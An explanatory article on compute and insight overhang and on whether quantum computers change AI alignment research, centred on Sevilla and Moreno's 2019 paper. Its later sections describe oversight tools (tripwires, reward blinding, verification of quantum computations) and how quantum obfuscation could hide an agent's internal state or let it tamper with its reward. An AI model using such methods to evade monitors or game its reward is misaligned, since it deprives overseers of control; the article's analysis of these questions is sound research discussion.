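# Compute overhang and insight overhang: what faster hardware, including quantum computers, does and does not change for AI safety

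## What compute overhang and insight overhang mean

A compute overhang exists when more computing power is available than current artificial intelligence (AI) methods use, so that AI systems can quickly become more capable once someone uses the surplus. It is also called a "hardware overhang" or "computing overhang". The idea comes from attempts to forecast how fast events would move around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Safety researchers care about overhangs because a sudden rise in ability leaves people little time to find out how a new system behaves and correct its faults.

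The idea depends on the distinction between hardware and software. Hardware is the machinery, mainly chips, and engineers rate it in operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. Software is the method the chips carry out, and its core is the algorithm, a step-by-step procedure. In modern AI, training a system is also distinct from running it. During training, a computer adjusts the system's internal numbers until it does its task well. Training takes more computing than running by several powers of ten, so a developer who has just finished training a system already has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post about chess programs, connects this difference in computing directly to the overhang.

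An insight overhang would be a similar stored-up jump, but in theoretical understanding. The newer and much rarer phrase comes from Sevilla and Moreno (2019). Their paper, *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, argued that quantum computers would make computation faster without providing insight into how to make AI safe.

### Many copies at once

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page from AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, gives the plainest statement of the original idea. It defines an overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software for one. The owners of that hardware could turn it over to AI, so many other powerful systems would probably follow the first almost at once. If the software instead arrives while the hardware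 is still expensive, the first powerful system costs a lot to run, and such systems stay rare for a while.

Suppose a computing cluster performs 10^20 operations a second, and a new program does the work of one skilled person using 10^15 operations a second. The cluster could run 100,000 copies on the day the program first works. If the program needed 10^20 operations a second, the same cluster could run only one copy. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many operations such a program would need.

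The owner of the cluster might prefer speed to numbers. Salamon (2011), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that a brain runs at a fixed rate while a program can move to whatever hardware is available. She reasoned that if software is what holds AI back, the hardware available when the software is ready may run it far faster than a person thinks. Speed matters most for a job in which each step depends on the result of the one before. One worker who thinks a thousand times faster might finish such a job in an afternoon, while a hundred thousand ordinary workers could not. However, a cluster is a large collection of chips working side by side, so it is better suited to running extra copies than one very fast copy.

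### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Whether to expect an overhang depends on what is holding AI back. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, turned that observation into an argument about timing. ("Singularity" was the common word for a period of extremely rapid progress driven by machine intelligence.) They started from a line of reasoning that they found in several earlier writers, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec:

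1. Hardware keeps improving exponentially, and within a few decades processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap.
2. Once such power is cheap, someone will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg gave a fuller account of the case in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). It adds a step to the chain, in which human-level AI leads to an "intelligence explosion", with AI systems repeatedly improving AI systems. Sandberg thought the claim about hardware was fairly safe. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because people can have a very fast computer without knowing what program to run on it.

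The historical evidence that Shulman and Sandberg collected gives the critics some support. Better hardware had brought large gains in chess, computer vision and text processing, but in many domains the link was weak, and software improvements often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not made a comparable leap. Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research. New algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that take time, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

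The argument then depends on what one thinks the bottleneck is. If it is hardware, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine big enough to run it, and the first such system uses nearly all the hardware its makers have. Little is left for extra copies, so the number and speed of AI systems can grow only as fast as hardware does.

Now suppose that software is the obstacle. Hardware keeps improving past human equivalence while researchers are still looking for the missing ideas. When they find them, the hardware is already much more powerful than it needs to be, so developers can immediately run many copies of the AI, or fast ones.

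A little arithmetic shows how strongly the delay matters. Let hardware double every two years, and start the clock in the year when the largest project can afford exactly one copy. If the software comes ten years later, the project can run 32 copies on the first day, and after twenty years the number is 1,024. The 100,000 copies of the earlier example correspond to a delay of about 33 years. (The doubling time is an assumption made for the illustration.)

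It follows that an optimist about software should expect AI early, with growth that at first only keeps pace with hardware, while a pessimist should expect it late, with very sharp growth. This conclusion gave Sandberg's post its title. He thought it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth. The late, sharp case worried him because most societies would be unprepared for it and whoever got there first would be tempted to cut corners on safety. He raised the idea of deliberately slowing hardware progress, but doubted that anyone would want to.

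Two points in this argument are open to challenge. The first is how much the surplus hardware helps. Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the fast hardware it has. But if research has steps that extra people cannot shorten, extra copies of an artificial researcher cannot shorten them either. A faster copy could get through some of these steps sooner, but not experiments that take a fixed time in the physical world. The writer Kevin Kelly has made a similar objection to forecasts of explosive progress, arguing that faster thought soon has to wait for slower processes.

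The other challenge is that a large surplus may never build up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included hardware in his explanation of how AI might quickly become far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his fourth chapter used by an online reading group, says that a project could grow by several powers of ten just by buying more hardware. One participant wondered why the project would not have bought the hardware already, if it is cheap, useful and able to partly make up for poor software.

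Someone replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it does nothing until it suddenly works, but conceded that one would then have to explain the sudden jump in the algorithm. Another suggestion was that a human-level system could earn or steal money for more hardware. That would matter for a few people in a basement, but much less for a government project that was already spending all it could.

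The main question is how well hardware can substitute for missing ideas. If it substitutes well, ambitious developers will use up much of the surplus hardware to reach AGI sooner. An overhang of the 2010 kind requires a missing idea that no affordable amount of hardware can replace.

### A term with no agreed definition

Writers since 2010 have used "overhang" in several ways. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this literature appeared, defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. This definition emphasizes the point at which algorithms begin to use the hardware well, rather than the stock of hardware, which is the focus of AI Impacts' definition.

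Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, concluded that the term has no consensus definition. He had seen researchers use several, and his friends gave different answers when he asked them what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this concept was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, someone could train a human-level AI on very little hardware, which makes the statement almost trivially true and unimportant. A claim that there is enough hardware is informative only if it also specifies how good the algorithms are.

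He suggested his own standard definition, in which a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One can at least try to measure this. It depends on how much hardware a laboratory uses now and how much it could use if it wanted to, and the world's total supply of chips matters only insofar as it affects these amounts. Still, he thought people would do better to avoid the term or define it each time.

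One commenter objected that Stein-Perlman's definition has little to do with Bostrom's question of how quickly things move once AGI exists, and proposed replacing the single term with two.

A *pre-AGI* compute overhang exists to the degree that someone could invent an algorithm good enough for AGI before developers have scaled training runs as far as they could. Such an overhang could exist today if current algorithms, with obvious adjustments, would be enough for AGI at some scale below the maximum. It could also exist if current algorithms fall short but a few important, findable insights would close the gap.

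A *post-AGI* compute overhang is the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and the intelligence that better algorithms, found with its help, would produce with the same amount of compute. The gap would exist because the first AGI's algorithms will probably be far from the best possible. The commenter first described this as a gap in compute, then corrected the description after Stein-Perlman asked what was being compared with what.

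The post-AGI version is close to what people now call a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is about AI systems that automate AI research and find ways to get much more performance out of existing chips. Such progress could be especially fast because it would not have to wait for new hardware to be made. In that scenario, the overhang is the extra performance that the first automated researchers can still get from the hardware they already run on.

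### Insight overhang and the opposite meanings of "algorithmic overhang"

Sevilla and Moreno used "compute overhang" loosely and did not define "insight overhang", so its meaning has to be inferred from their discussion of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. They believed that alignment research needed formalisation before it could progress, meaning that someone had to turn a vague problem into a precise mathematical statement whose solutions people can propose and check. On this reading, an insight overhang is a stock of new theoretical understanding that some development would suddenly make available. Quantum computing would have produced one if its theory had provided the concepts that alignment researchers lacked.

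The phrase "insight overhang" does not seem to have caught on with other writers, and the analogy with compute overhang is imperfect. One can count idle chips, but it is harder to say what unused understanding would look like. The closest equivalent may be a set of partial results, scattered through the literature, that nobody has yet put together.

In the abstract of the same article, Sevilla and Moreno call insight overhang "algorithmic overhang". Elsewhere, that term can mean nearly the opposite. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a forum post, predicts that the human brain learns by a radically better algorithm than today's neural networks, that a handful of papers could describe this algorithm, and that it would be running at scale on ordinary computers within ten years of publication. The post uses the term for a surplus of hardware with the algorithm missing, whereas Sevilla and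 Moreno used it for a surplus of ideas.

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that its wording conflicted with the usual term for this situation, "hardware overhang," and suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as a clearer name. The post's writer agreed that this was what the prediction described and, when asked how likely it was, put the probability at 10% or more.

The second and more important reversal concerns whether hardware or software comes first. In the sense used from Shulman and Sandberg to AI Impacts, the hardware exists before the software that can use it. With quantum computing, the algorithm would come first, already written down but too slow to use until someone builds a machine that can run it. Sevilla and Moreno called the result "equivalent to compute overhang", and worried that it would bring into practical use algorithms more opaque or less safe than designers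 would otherwise choose.

AI Impacts contrasts an overhang with the case in which software arrives before cheap hardware, so that powerful AI starts out expensive and rare. Even in that case, a sudden improvement in hardware could create an overhang and lead to a jump in AI capabilities. If machines improve by a steady few per cent a month, an algorithm that was too expensive to run becomes affordable gradually, first for the richest users and then for others. But a new kind of machine that cut the time for a computation a millionfold in one step would leave computing power well ahead of the methods in use, and people could then use the algorithm to exploit that power.

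### One curve for both directions

Both directions fit on a single diagram. Put hardware on one axis, in operations per second, and the quality of software on the other, as the amount of useful work it gets from each operation. In the simplest model, performance is the product of the two:

performance = hardware × software quality

Combinations with the same product perform equally well and form a falling curve. *Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's notes on Bostrom's fourteenth chapter, sketches such curves, which economists call indifference curves. Moving along one of them means replacing understanding with brute force or the reverse, and Bostrom thought a world rich in hardware would probably lean towards brute force.

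Three invented methods, all with the same performance, show what happens when the cluster from the earlier example meets the curve.

| Method | Operations per second it needs | What a cluster with 10^20 operations per second can do |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 10^25 | Cannot run it at full speed; needs 100,000 times more hardware |
| Middling | 10^20 | Runs one copy |
| Refined | 10^15 | Runs 100,000 copies |

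If the cluster's owner has only the middling method and then discovers the refined one, the same hardware can run 100,000 copies instead of one. This is the older kind of overhang. Sevilla and Moreno had in mind a case where the owner knows only the crude method and can't use it until a machine 100,000 times faster arrives. The owner's understanding has not improved, and the method that comes into use is the one that contains the least insight.

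Go programs are a real example of such trade-offs. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* compares a strong program, Mogo, with a weaker one, FatMan, as their hardware repeatedly doubles. Mogo starts with 64 simulated games and FatMan with 1,024, sixteen times as many. AI Impacts used comparisons like this to draw indifference curves for Go, and inferred that if software in general behaves this way, the first human-level AI might need far more or far less hardware than a human brain.

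Better algorithms can also contribute more than better hardware. LessWrong's wiki cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology about a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. One planning problem is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that the two factors multiply and that neither is always larger. More recently, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had limited access to hardware, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits algorithms with bringing DeepSeek's models to the level of the leading ones.

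The model has weak points, several of which AI Impacts listed in *Research topic: Hardware, software and AI*. "Software quality" may not be one measurable thing. Performance also depends on training data, which the formula leaves out, and different problems may have curves of quite different shapes. The simple product also assumes that enough hardware can always make up for a bad method. The curve may not even exist for a problem that nobody has stated precisely, because there is no agreed measure of performance to hold constant.

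### Quantum computing in brief

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer stores it in qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1 whose weights, called amplitudes, are complex numbers. A group of *n* qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2^*n* possible strings of 0s and 1s, so 50 qubits have about 10^15 amplitudes.

Reading the qubits, called measurement, yields a single string, with probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition. The machine therefore cannot simply try 10^15 answers and return the best. It is also impossible to copy an unknown quantum state and measure the copy. Estimating all the amplitudes requires preparing and measuring the state a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes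 of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers grow before measurement.

A speedup is a reduction in the time a computation takes. It is quadratic if *N* steps become about the square root of *N*, and exponential if the step count drops from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem, for instance from 2^*n* to *n*^3. If *n* = 100 and every machine runs a billion steps a second, the original 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years. A quadratic speedup cuts this to about 13 days, and an exponential speedup to *n*^3 steps cuts it to a thousandth of a second. Sevilla and Moreno noted that the gain from quantum computers is usually only quadratic. The exponential speedups, such as those for factoring large numbers and simulating quantum systems, are measured against the best ordinary algorithms found so far.

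## The 2019 argument that quantum computers bring speed but not insight

Sevilla and Moreno wrote their paper to settle their own disagreement about whether existing alignment research would still be useful if advanced AI systems came to depend on quantum computers. Jaime Sevilla was a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and Pablo Moreno was a doctoral student in quantum computing in Madrid. This background comes from a discussion of the paper's abridged version on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Sevilla also said that they would have pressed harder for quantum experts to join the field if quantum machines had threatened the assumptions of current research. Instead, they concluded only "weakly" that knowledge of quantum computing was unlikely to help with the problems holding alignment back.

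### The steps of the argument

The reasoning starts from the way research in computer science has usually progressed:

1. Researchers first formalise a problem. They then look for solutions, which are at first only theoretical, then inefficient, and finally practical.
2. Quantum computing has so far helped people find efficient solutions to problems that someone had already formalised.
3. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a formalisation that captures their whole problem.
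4. They can therefore treat a quantum computer as a black-box accelerator, meaning a device that speeds up some computations and whose inner workings they can ignore.
5. Quantum computing will help alignment only in a later phase, by making safe methods efficient enough to compete.

The model for the first step was computer chess, from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950 paper to the 1997 Deep Blue match. Factoring illustrates the second step. Mathematicians had long known exactly what it means to split a number into its prime factors, and Shor's algorithm gave them a much faster way to do it.

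Researchers have stated only some parts of the alignment problem precisely. Sevilla and Moreno's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers what that person is trying to achieve. A faster computer could run such a program in less time, but the program's designers would still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from and what it should do when people want incompatible things.

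The fourth step combines the claim that a quantum computer does what an ordinary computer could do in principle, only faster, with the claim that studying quantum computing will not give researchers new ways to think about alignment. Sevilla and Moreno treated the lack of a known counterexample to the second claim as empirical support for the first. But the two are independent, since quantum computers could offer only speed while the theory behind them contained many ideas that are useful elsewhere.

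### When speed favours the less safe method

In a side note, Sevilla and Moreno applied the same reasoning to research on AI capabilities, and again expected no new formal insights from quantum computing. However, they thought the speedup might make practical some algorithms that researchers had considered too inefficient to use. They found this concerning to the extent that a compute overhang leads to more opaque or less safe algorithms, but they did not argue that it does. Sevilla kept the same condition in *Quantum Computing*, a follow-up report for philanthropists.

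For example, suppose a developer's budget covers 10^25 operations. One method needs 10^24 operations, and its designers understand it well. A brute-force method gives better results for reasons nobody can explain, but it needs 10^27. Then a new machine does everything a thousand times faster for the same money.

| Method | Operations needed | Old machine | Machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
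| Understood | 10^24 | Runs on a tenth of the budget | Runs on a ten-thousandth of the budget |
| Brute-force | 10^27 | Needs 100 times the budget | Runs on a tenth of the budget |
| Safe but costly, if someone has written it down | 10^27 | Needs 100 times the budget | Runs on a tenth of the budget |
| Safe, but nobody has formalised it | No figure exists | Cannot run | Cannot run |

The brute-force method becomes usable, but the developer has no new theorem about it. The developer can now learn something by running it and observing what it does. But they can sell the method as soon as they can test it at full scale.

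A faster machine does not in itself favour safe or unsafe methods. If someone has already written down a safe method that needs too much computation to be practical, the speedup makes it usable too. The speedup favours unsafe methods only if the algorithms that need better hardware include powerful unsafe ones and no safe one of similar power. Sevilla and Moreno thought this was true of alignment, because nobody had stated the problem and so nobody could write down a solution. The worry therefore depends more on the state of alignment research than on quantum computers.

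Knowing a safe method would not be enough if it needed ten times as much computation as its rival. A uniform speedup would make the safe method practical to run but leave that ratio unchanged, so a developer in a hurry would still have a reason to choose the rival.

A real quantum speedup would help some methods more than others. The common quadratic kind applies to search, and it would cut 10^27 search steps to about 3 × 10^13, before allowing for the fact that each quantum step is slower. A method whose designers used their understanding to avoid searching would gain little, so the speedup somewhat favours brute force.

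However, Sevilla's own candidate for a "dormant" algorithm that quantum computers might revive was the Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for quantities and whose arrows show how one affects another. People can often follow the reasoning in such a diagram more easily than in a neural network. If quantum computers favoured Bayes nets, the overhang might make AI less opaque.

Sevilla also thought that quantum computers would remain specialised machines owned by large companies, because they need extreme physical conditions. Outsiders might rent time on them, but a regulator could track the hardware fairly easily. That would make this overhang easier to anticipate than one built from ordinary chips.

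### Speedup, obfuscation and isolation

Sevilla and Moreno condensed the physics into three rules of thumb. The first, quantum speedup, is that a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than an ordinary one. They justified it with three classes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer with a supply of random numbers can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. BQP is the quantum equivalent. EXP contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve without error in exponential time. The classes sit inside one another:

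BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ EXP

BPP lies inside BQP because a quantum computer can carry out any ordinary computation efficiently. BQP lies inside EXP because an ordinary computer can store every amplitude of a quantum state and update the list after each operation. For 100 qubits the list has about 10^30 entries, so the simulation would be impractically slow, but it would finish. Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than BPP.

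Their name for the difficulty of reading a quantum computer's state while it runs is quantum obfuscation. An overseer has a few options, all of them limited:

- Tomography, which estimates all the amplitudes by repeated preparation and measurement, takes at least about 10^15 repetitions for 50 qubits, or some 30 years at a million a second.
- Amplitude estimation concentrates on a single amplitude. Its cost can also grow exponentially with the number of qubits.
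- A swap test compares the state with a second one and estimates how much they overlap. Its cost does not depend on the number of qubits, but it rises with the square of the precision. An estimate good to 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs and one good to 0.001 takes about a million, with each run using up a copy.

The overseer can therefore check cheaply whether a state resembles a particular reference state, but cannot cheaply find out what an unfamiliar state is.

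Quantum isolation is the rule that when a quantum computer interacts with the outside world, part of its state becomes classical, settling into definite 0s and 1s. Such an interaction has the same effect as a measurement. Engineers put much of their effort into preventing it, because stray heat or radiation can ruin a computation.

### Incentive design and active oversight

Sevilla and Moreno divided alignment strategies into two types to find out where these rules matter. Incentive design means designing an agent to have desirable goals and verifying this in advance. Active oversight means monitoring an agent that may not be safe, and interrupting or modifying it when some measure indicates trouble. They expected a complete solution to include both.

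Sevilla and Moreno argued that incentive design does not depend on hardware. Safety researchers do not ask whether an agent will run on graphics chips or ordinary processors, and they need not ask whether it will run on qubits. They can reason about an equivalent ordinary program, even if it would be exponentially slower. Sevilla and Moreno did not think this difference in speed mattered, because a design that is safe only as long as the agent cannot get exponentially more computing power should not be called safe.

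That standard is too strict. Banks rely on encryption that an attacker with exponentially more computing power could break, and they are right to do so as long as no attacker has it. Suppose a developer uses a cryptographic key to control what an AI system may do, and the key's security depends on factoring being hard. The control would hold against any ordinary computer but fail against a large quantum one. An alignment researcher who treated quantum computers purely as a black box could miss this, but fixing it would not require studying much quantum theory, because encryption believed to resist quantum computers already exists.

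Sevilla and Moreno themselves raised another objection, that quantum computing might influence which AI designs succeed. Researchers who knew the successful design could make assumptions that simplify the alignment problem, but Sevilla and Moreno left open whether anyone could predict such features reliably. Sevilla later asked whether there would ever be a true quantum agent, or only an ordinary agent that uses quantum subroutines. Sultanow, Tehrani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Agents*, proposed a formal definition of a quantum agent and built three proof-of-concept prototypes. These prototypes cannot show which design will succeed, which alignment researchers would need to know to make such assumptions.

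### Four possible exceptions

Sevilla and Moreno reviewed three bodies of alignment work: the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agendas of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Iterated Distillation and Amplification proposal. Most of this work was incentive design, so they expected little disruption from quantum computing, but they found four topics within active oversight where it might matter.

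**Tripwires** are mechanisms that raise an alarm or step in when an agent tries to interfere with its own reward. Some would inspect the agent's internal state. If part of the agent ran on a quantum computer, an overseer could read the inputs and outputs of the quantum subroutines but not what happened in between. Sevilla and Moreno noted that a badly aligned system might have easier ways to hide information than using quantum subroutines.

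They also sketched a tripwire that runs inside the quantum computation. If a forbidden condition occurs in any branch of the superposition, the machine sets an extra flag qubit in that branch and freezes it. The overseer then uses amplitude estimation to check whether the flag is set in any branch.

This is physically possible up to a point. If no branch has set the flag, measuring it gives 0 with certainty and leaves the rest of the state undisturbed. If the flagged branches have a combined probability of one in a million, the overseer would need about a million runs to notice by plain measurement, but only about a thousand with amplitude estimation. If only one of 2^50 equally weighted branches has set the flag, even amplitude estimation needs around 30 million repetitions, so checking every branch takes a lot of computation. The designer must also specify the forbidden condition exactly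 enough to build it into a circuit, which brings back the problem of formalisation.

**Adversarial blinding** means preventing an agent from learning how its reward is generated, so that it cannot exploit the process. Some probability distributions are easy for a quantum computer to sample and, as far as anyone knows, exponentially hard for an ordinary one. An overseer with a quantum computer could use one of these to generate a reward that the agent cannot predict, as long as the agent has no access to a quantum computer. Ordinary cryptography can already produce numbers that are unpredictable without a secret key, and making a reward unpredictable does not ensure that it rewards the right behaviour.

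Informed oversight is the problem of checking that an agent behaves safely without needing ever more resources as the agent grows stronger. An overseer with a quantum computer might do some checks in polynomial time that would take the agent exponential time. Sevilla and Moreno connected this to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, in which a trusted system with extra resources helps to train and check a stronger successor. During the check, only the trusted system would have a quantum computer. In the abridged post they called this use of unequal hardware "quantum asymmetry". They doubted whether anyone could reliably keep the successor away from quantum hardware until the check was over.

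**Side effects** are unintended influences that a system has on the world. A quantum computer's state becomes partly classical when it interacts with its surroundings, but Sevilla and Moreno argued that an overseer can't detect interactions by looking for classical parts, for two reasons. First, some qubits can have definite values without any interaction. In an equal superposition of 00 and 01, for instance, the left-hand qubit is 0 in both branches. Second, the overseer has to measure the state to look for a collapse, and measuring it causes one. A quantum computer also does not naturally confine an AI, because a program can still send a signal out, though it loses part of its superposition in doing so.

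### Checking the answers of a quantum computer

The oversight problem changes when the agent has a quantum computer and the overseer does not. Some answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can multiply two proposed factors to see whether they give the original number. But many quantum computations have answers that cannot be checked so easily, and an ordinary computer would need exponential time to repeat the work.

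Researchers approach this with interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. A good protocol has completeness, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning a dishonest prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

The daunting version of the problem has an ordinary verifier, a single quantum prover and no unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Daniel Gottesman raised it in 2004, and it remains open. According to Mantri (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy*, protocols for every problem in BQP exist if one relaxes any one of these conditions:

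- The verifier can prepare or measure a few qubits at a time.
- The verifier questions two provers that share entangled qubits and cannot communicate with each other.
- The verifier is ordinary and there is one prover, but a problem called learning with errors is assumed to be hard even for quantum computers. Urmila Mahadev found this protocol in 2018.

Learning with errors is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Roughly, Mahadev's protocol makes the prover commit to a quantum state before it learns which measurement the verifier wants. A prover that could solve learning with errors could break that commitment.

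Mantri also gives a partial result without such an assumption, using an artificial problem that a quantum computer can solve exactly and an ordinary verifier can check with the quantum computer's help. The problem lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes built up from NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check). The chance that a false claim gets through is at most one in four, so ten independent repetitions bring it below one in a million. The result holds in a setting where everyone can consult the same black box of stored data, so it shows what is possible in principle but is not a protocol engineers could use. Mantri reports a 2026 result by Bouland and colleagues that rules out any protocol for all of BQP that works whatever the black box contains.

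Until recently, quantum obfuscation was also an obstacle for the protocols that work with ordinary verifiers. For some problems, the evidence for a "yes" answer is a quantum state, and the known checks used up many copies of it. Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026), in *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It*, built a protocol that needs only one copy. If a quantum verifier would accept the state almost certainly, the ordinary verifier does too, and the prover gets the state back almost undisturbed. If a quantum verifier would accept it only two times in three, the ordinary one accepts at least about one time in three. Soundness again depends on a version of the learning-with-errors assumption.

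An overseer can learn something reliable about a quantum state without reading it, by confirming a property that somebody specified in advance. This tells the overseer much less than reading the whole state would. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) calls the first protocol for this kind of check a breakthrough, but describes verification in domains other than quantum computation as largely unexplored.

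Verification has limited value for alignment. Suppose a company asks a quantum computer for the delivery plan that scores highest on some formula. A protocol could assure the company that the machine ran the agreed procedure, but not that the formula measures what the company wants. Verification protects against faulty or dishonest computation, but the central worry in alignment is that a machine will correctly compute the answer to the wrong problem.

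### Quantum proofs of ordinary theorems

Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which quantum computing had produced a formalisation of the kind alignment needs. This is weak evidence that it cannot, because quantum algorithms had been an active subject for only about 25 years, and few fields formalise another field's vague problem in that time. The search was also brief. Sevilla later estimated that he had spent about a month in total on quantum computing and AI. The absence of cases fits the view that such insights are rare in any field.

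Quantum computing has also given mathematicians ideas for work outside quantum mechanics. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (Drucker and de Wolf, 2009) surveys theorems that do not mention quantum mechanics but have quantum proofs. It compares this to using complex numbers to prove facts about ordinary numbers.

One of their examples is Jackson's theorem, which is about how closely a polynomial of degree *n* can imitate a continuous function *g* on the numbers from 0 to 1. A weaker result from around the same time, due to Bernstein, uses coins:

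1. Take a coin that lands heads with probability *x*, flip it *n* times, and apply *g* to the fraction of heads.
2. The average result, viewed as a function of *x*, is a polynomial of degree at most *n*.
3. The fraction of heads typically misses *x* by about 1/√*n*, so the polynomial misses *g* by roughly as much as *g* can vary over that distance.

Drucker and de Wolf kept the idea but used *n*^2 flips, whose fraction of heads differs from *x* by only about 1/*n*. A quantum algorithm can estimate that fraction accurately with at most *n*/2 look-ups. The average output of a quantum algorithm that makes *q* look-ups is a polynomial of degree at most 2*q*, so the degree is still at most *n*. For *n* = 10,000, the distance between the fraction of heads and *x* shrinks from about 0.01 to about 0.0001.

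Nobody has to run this algorithm, because it is only a step in the proof. Drucker and de Wolf admitted that the proof is not really simpler than older ones, since the quantum counting procedure contains similar trigonometry. In other cases the quantum work came first and led to new results. Scott Aaronson adapted a method for proving limits on quantum algorithms to ordinary algorithms, and obtained better bounds on how fast an algorithm can find a local minimum. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev found a quantum way to prove that a point is far from every point of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. They then used the same ideas to build a proof system without quantum mechanics.

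The black-box picture therefore understates the value of quantum theory as a source of ideas. It is more accurate on the narrower question of formalisation, because in these examples people already had a precise statement that they wanted to prove. The survey also supports the claim that there is no insight overhang. As Drucker and de Wolf pointed out, its proofs would be valid even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer. Researchers can already find such ideas with pencil and paper, so a working large machine would not make many of them available at once.

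### Alignment research after 2019

A recent account of alignment research complicates the premise that the field is stuck at formalisation. Scott Aaronson has worked on quantum computing for about 25 years and part-time on alignment for three or four, including two years on leave at OpenAI. Aaronson (2025), in *Archive for December, 2025*, a month of posts from his blog, described recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. Researchers have learned a great deal about training models with human feedback, provoking bad behaviour in them and looking inside them, mostly by trying things and seeing what works. Aaronson fears that methods with no theory behind them will fail when they matter most, against a system far more intelligent than people.

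*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still calls the alignment of such systems an unsolved problem. The plan it examines would have AI agents do experimental alignment work and build up "empirical safety cases", arguments from evidence that a particular system is safe. So researchers are already producing partial, practical solutions to a problem that nobody has formalised. The sequence of phases taken from computer chess does not allow for that.

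This weakens the claim that faster computers can help alignment only at a late stage, because a field that advances by experiment can use more computing power immediately. It is less clear that the field could use a quantum computer. Most of its experiments are on neural networks, and Aaronson expects quantum computers to bring only modest benefits to machine learning, and not soon.

The move towards experiments also makes the four exceptions more relevant than they were in 2019. Looking inside a model to see what it is doing is a form of active oversight, and quantum obfuscation would make this harder if important parts of the model ran on quantum hardware. Today's leading models run on ordinary chips, so an overseer can copy and read every number inside them.

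Aaronson's own career is a small test of whether knowing about quantum computing helps with alignment. His best-known contribution to AI safety is a way of watermarking text written by a language model. A model draws each next word at random from several candidates. His scheme replaces some of this randomness with numbers that look random but come from a secret key, so whoever holds the key can later detect the pattern. The probability of each word stays the same, so the quality of the text does not suffer. The scheme uses cryptography and no quantum mechanics. Aaronson also wrote that he still had no systematic answer to what a theorist can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or might. He is one person, but his experience fits what Sevilla and Moreno predicted.

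Some recent attempts to formalise alignment draw on complexity theory, a close relative of quantum computing theory. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses it to analyse alignment as a problem of people and AI agents reaching agreement. It also warns that interactive-proof methods apply to mathematically precise problems, where a verifier can efficiently identify exactly what has gone wrong.

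*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to extend those methods. An earlier proposal had two AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge, which assumes that the two are equally able and that one is truthful. The new protocols use a single AI system and allow its computation to consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement or the web. They work if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the source's replies are wrong, or if the source behaves like a simple polynomial. People's judgement might satisfy the first condition if their mistakes are rare and the answer does not depend on any few of them, but not if they are consistently wrong about the same important thing.

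These protocols and the ones for checking quantum computers both descend from the interactive proofs that complexity theorists developed in the 1980s. Someone who has spent years on quantum verification may well have skills useful for alignment, but the useful part would be their knowledge of interactive proofs.

### Replies and later assessments

One forum reader suggested that understanding how quantum computers could serve different kinds of machine learning might help people forecast when advanced AI will arrive and what it will look like. They could then choose better among alignment agendas, even if the knowledge didn't advance any one of them. Sevilla and Moreno had barely considered this use. Sevilla agreed with the reader, and said he would be "medium excited" if someone looked informally into which algorithms could benefit. But he saw little point in studying the question in depth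 unless one was fairly confident that quantum computers would arrive before transformative AI and become a core part of it.

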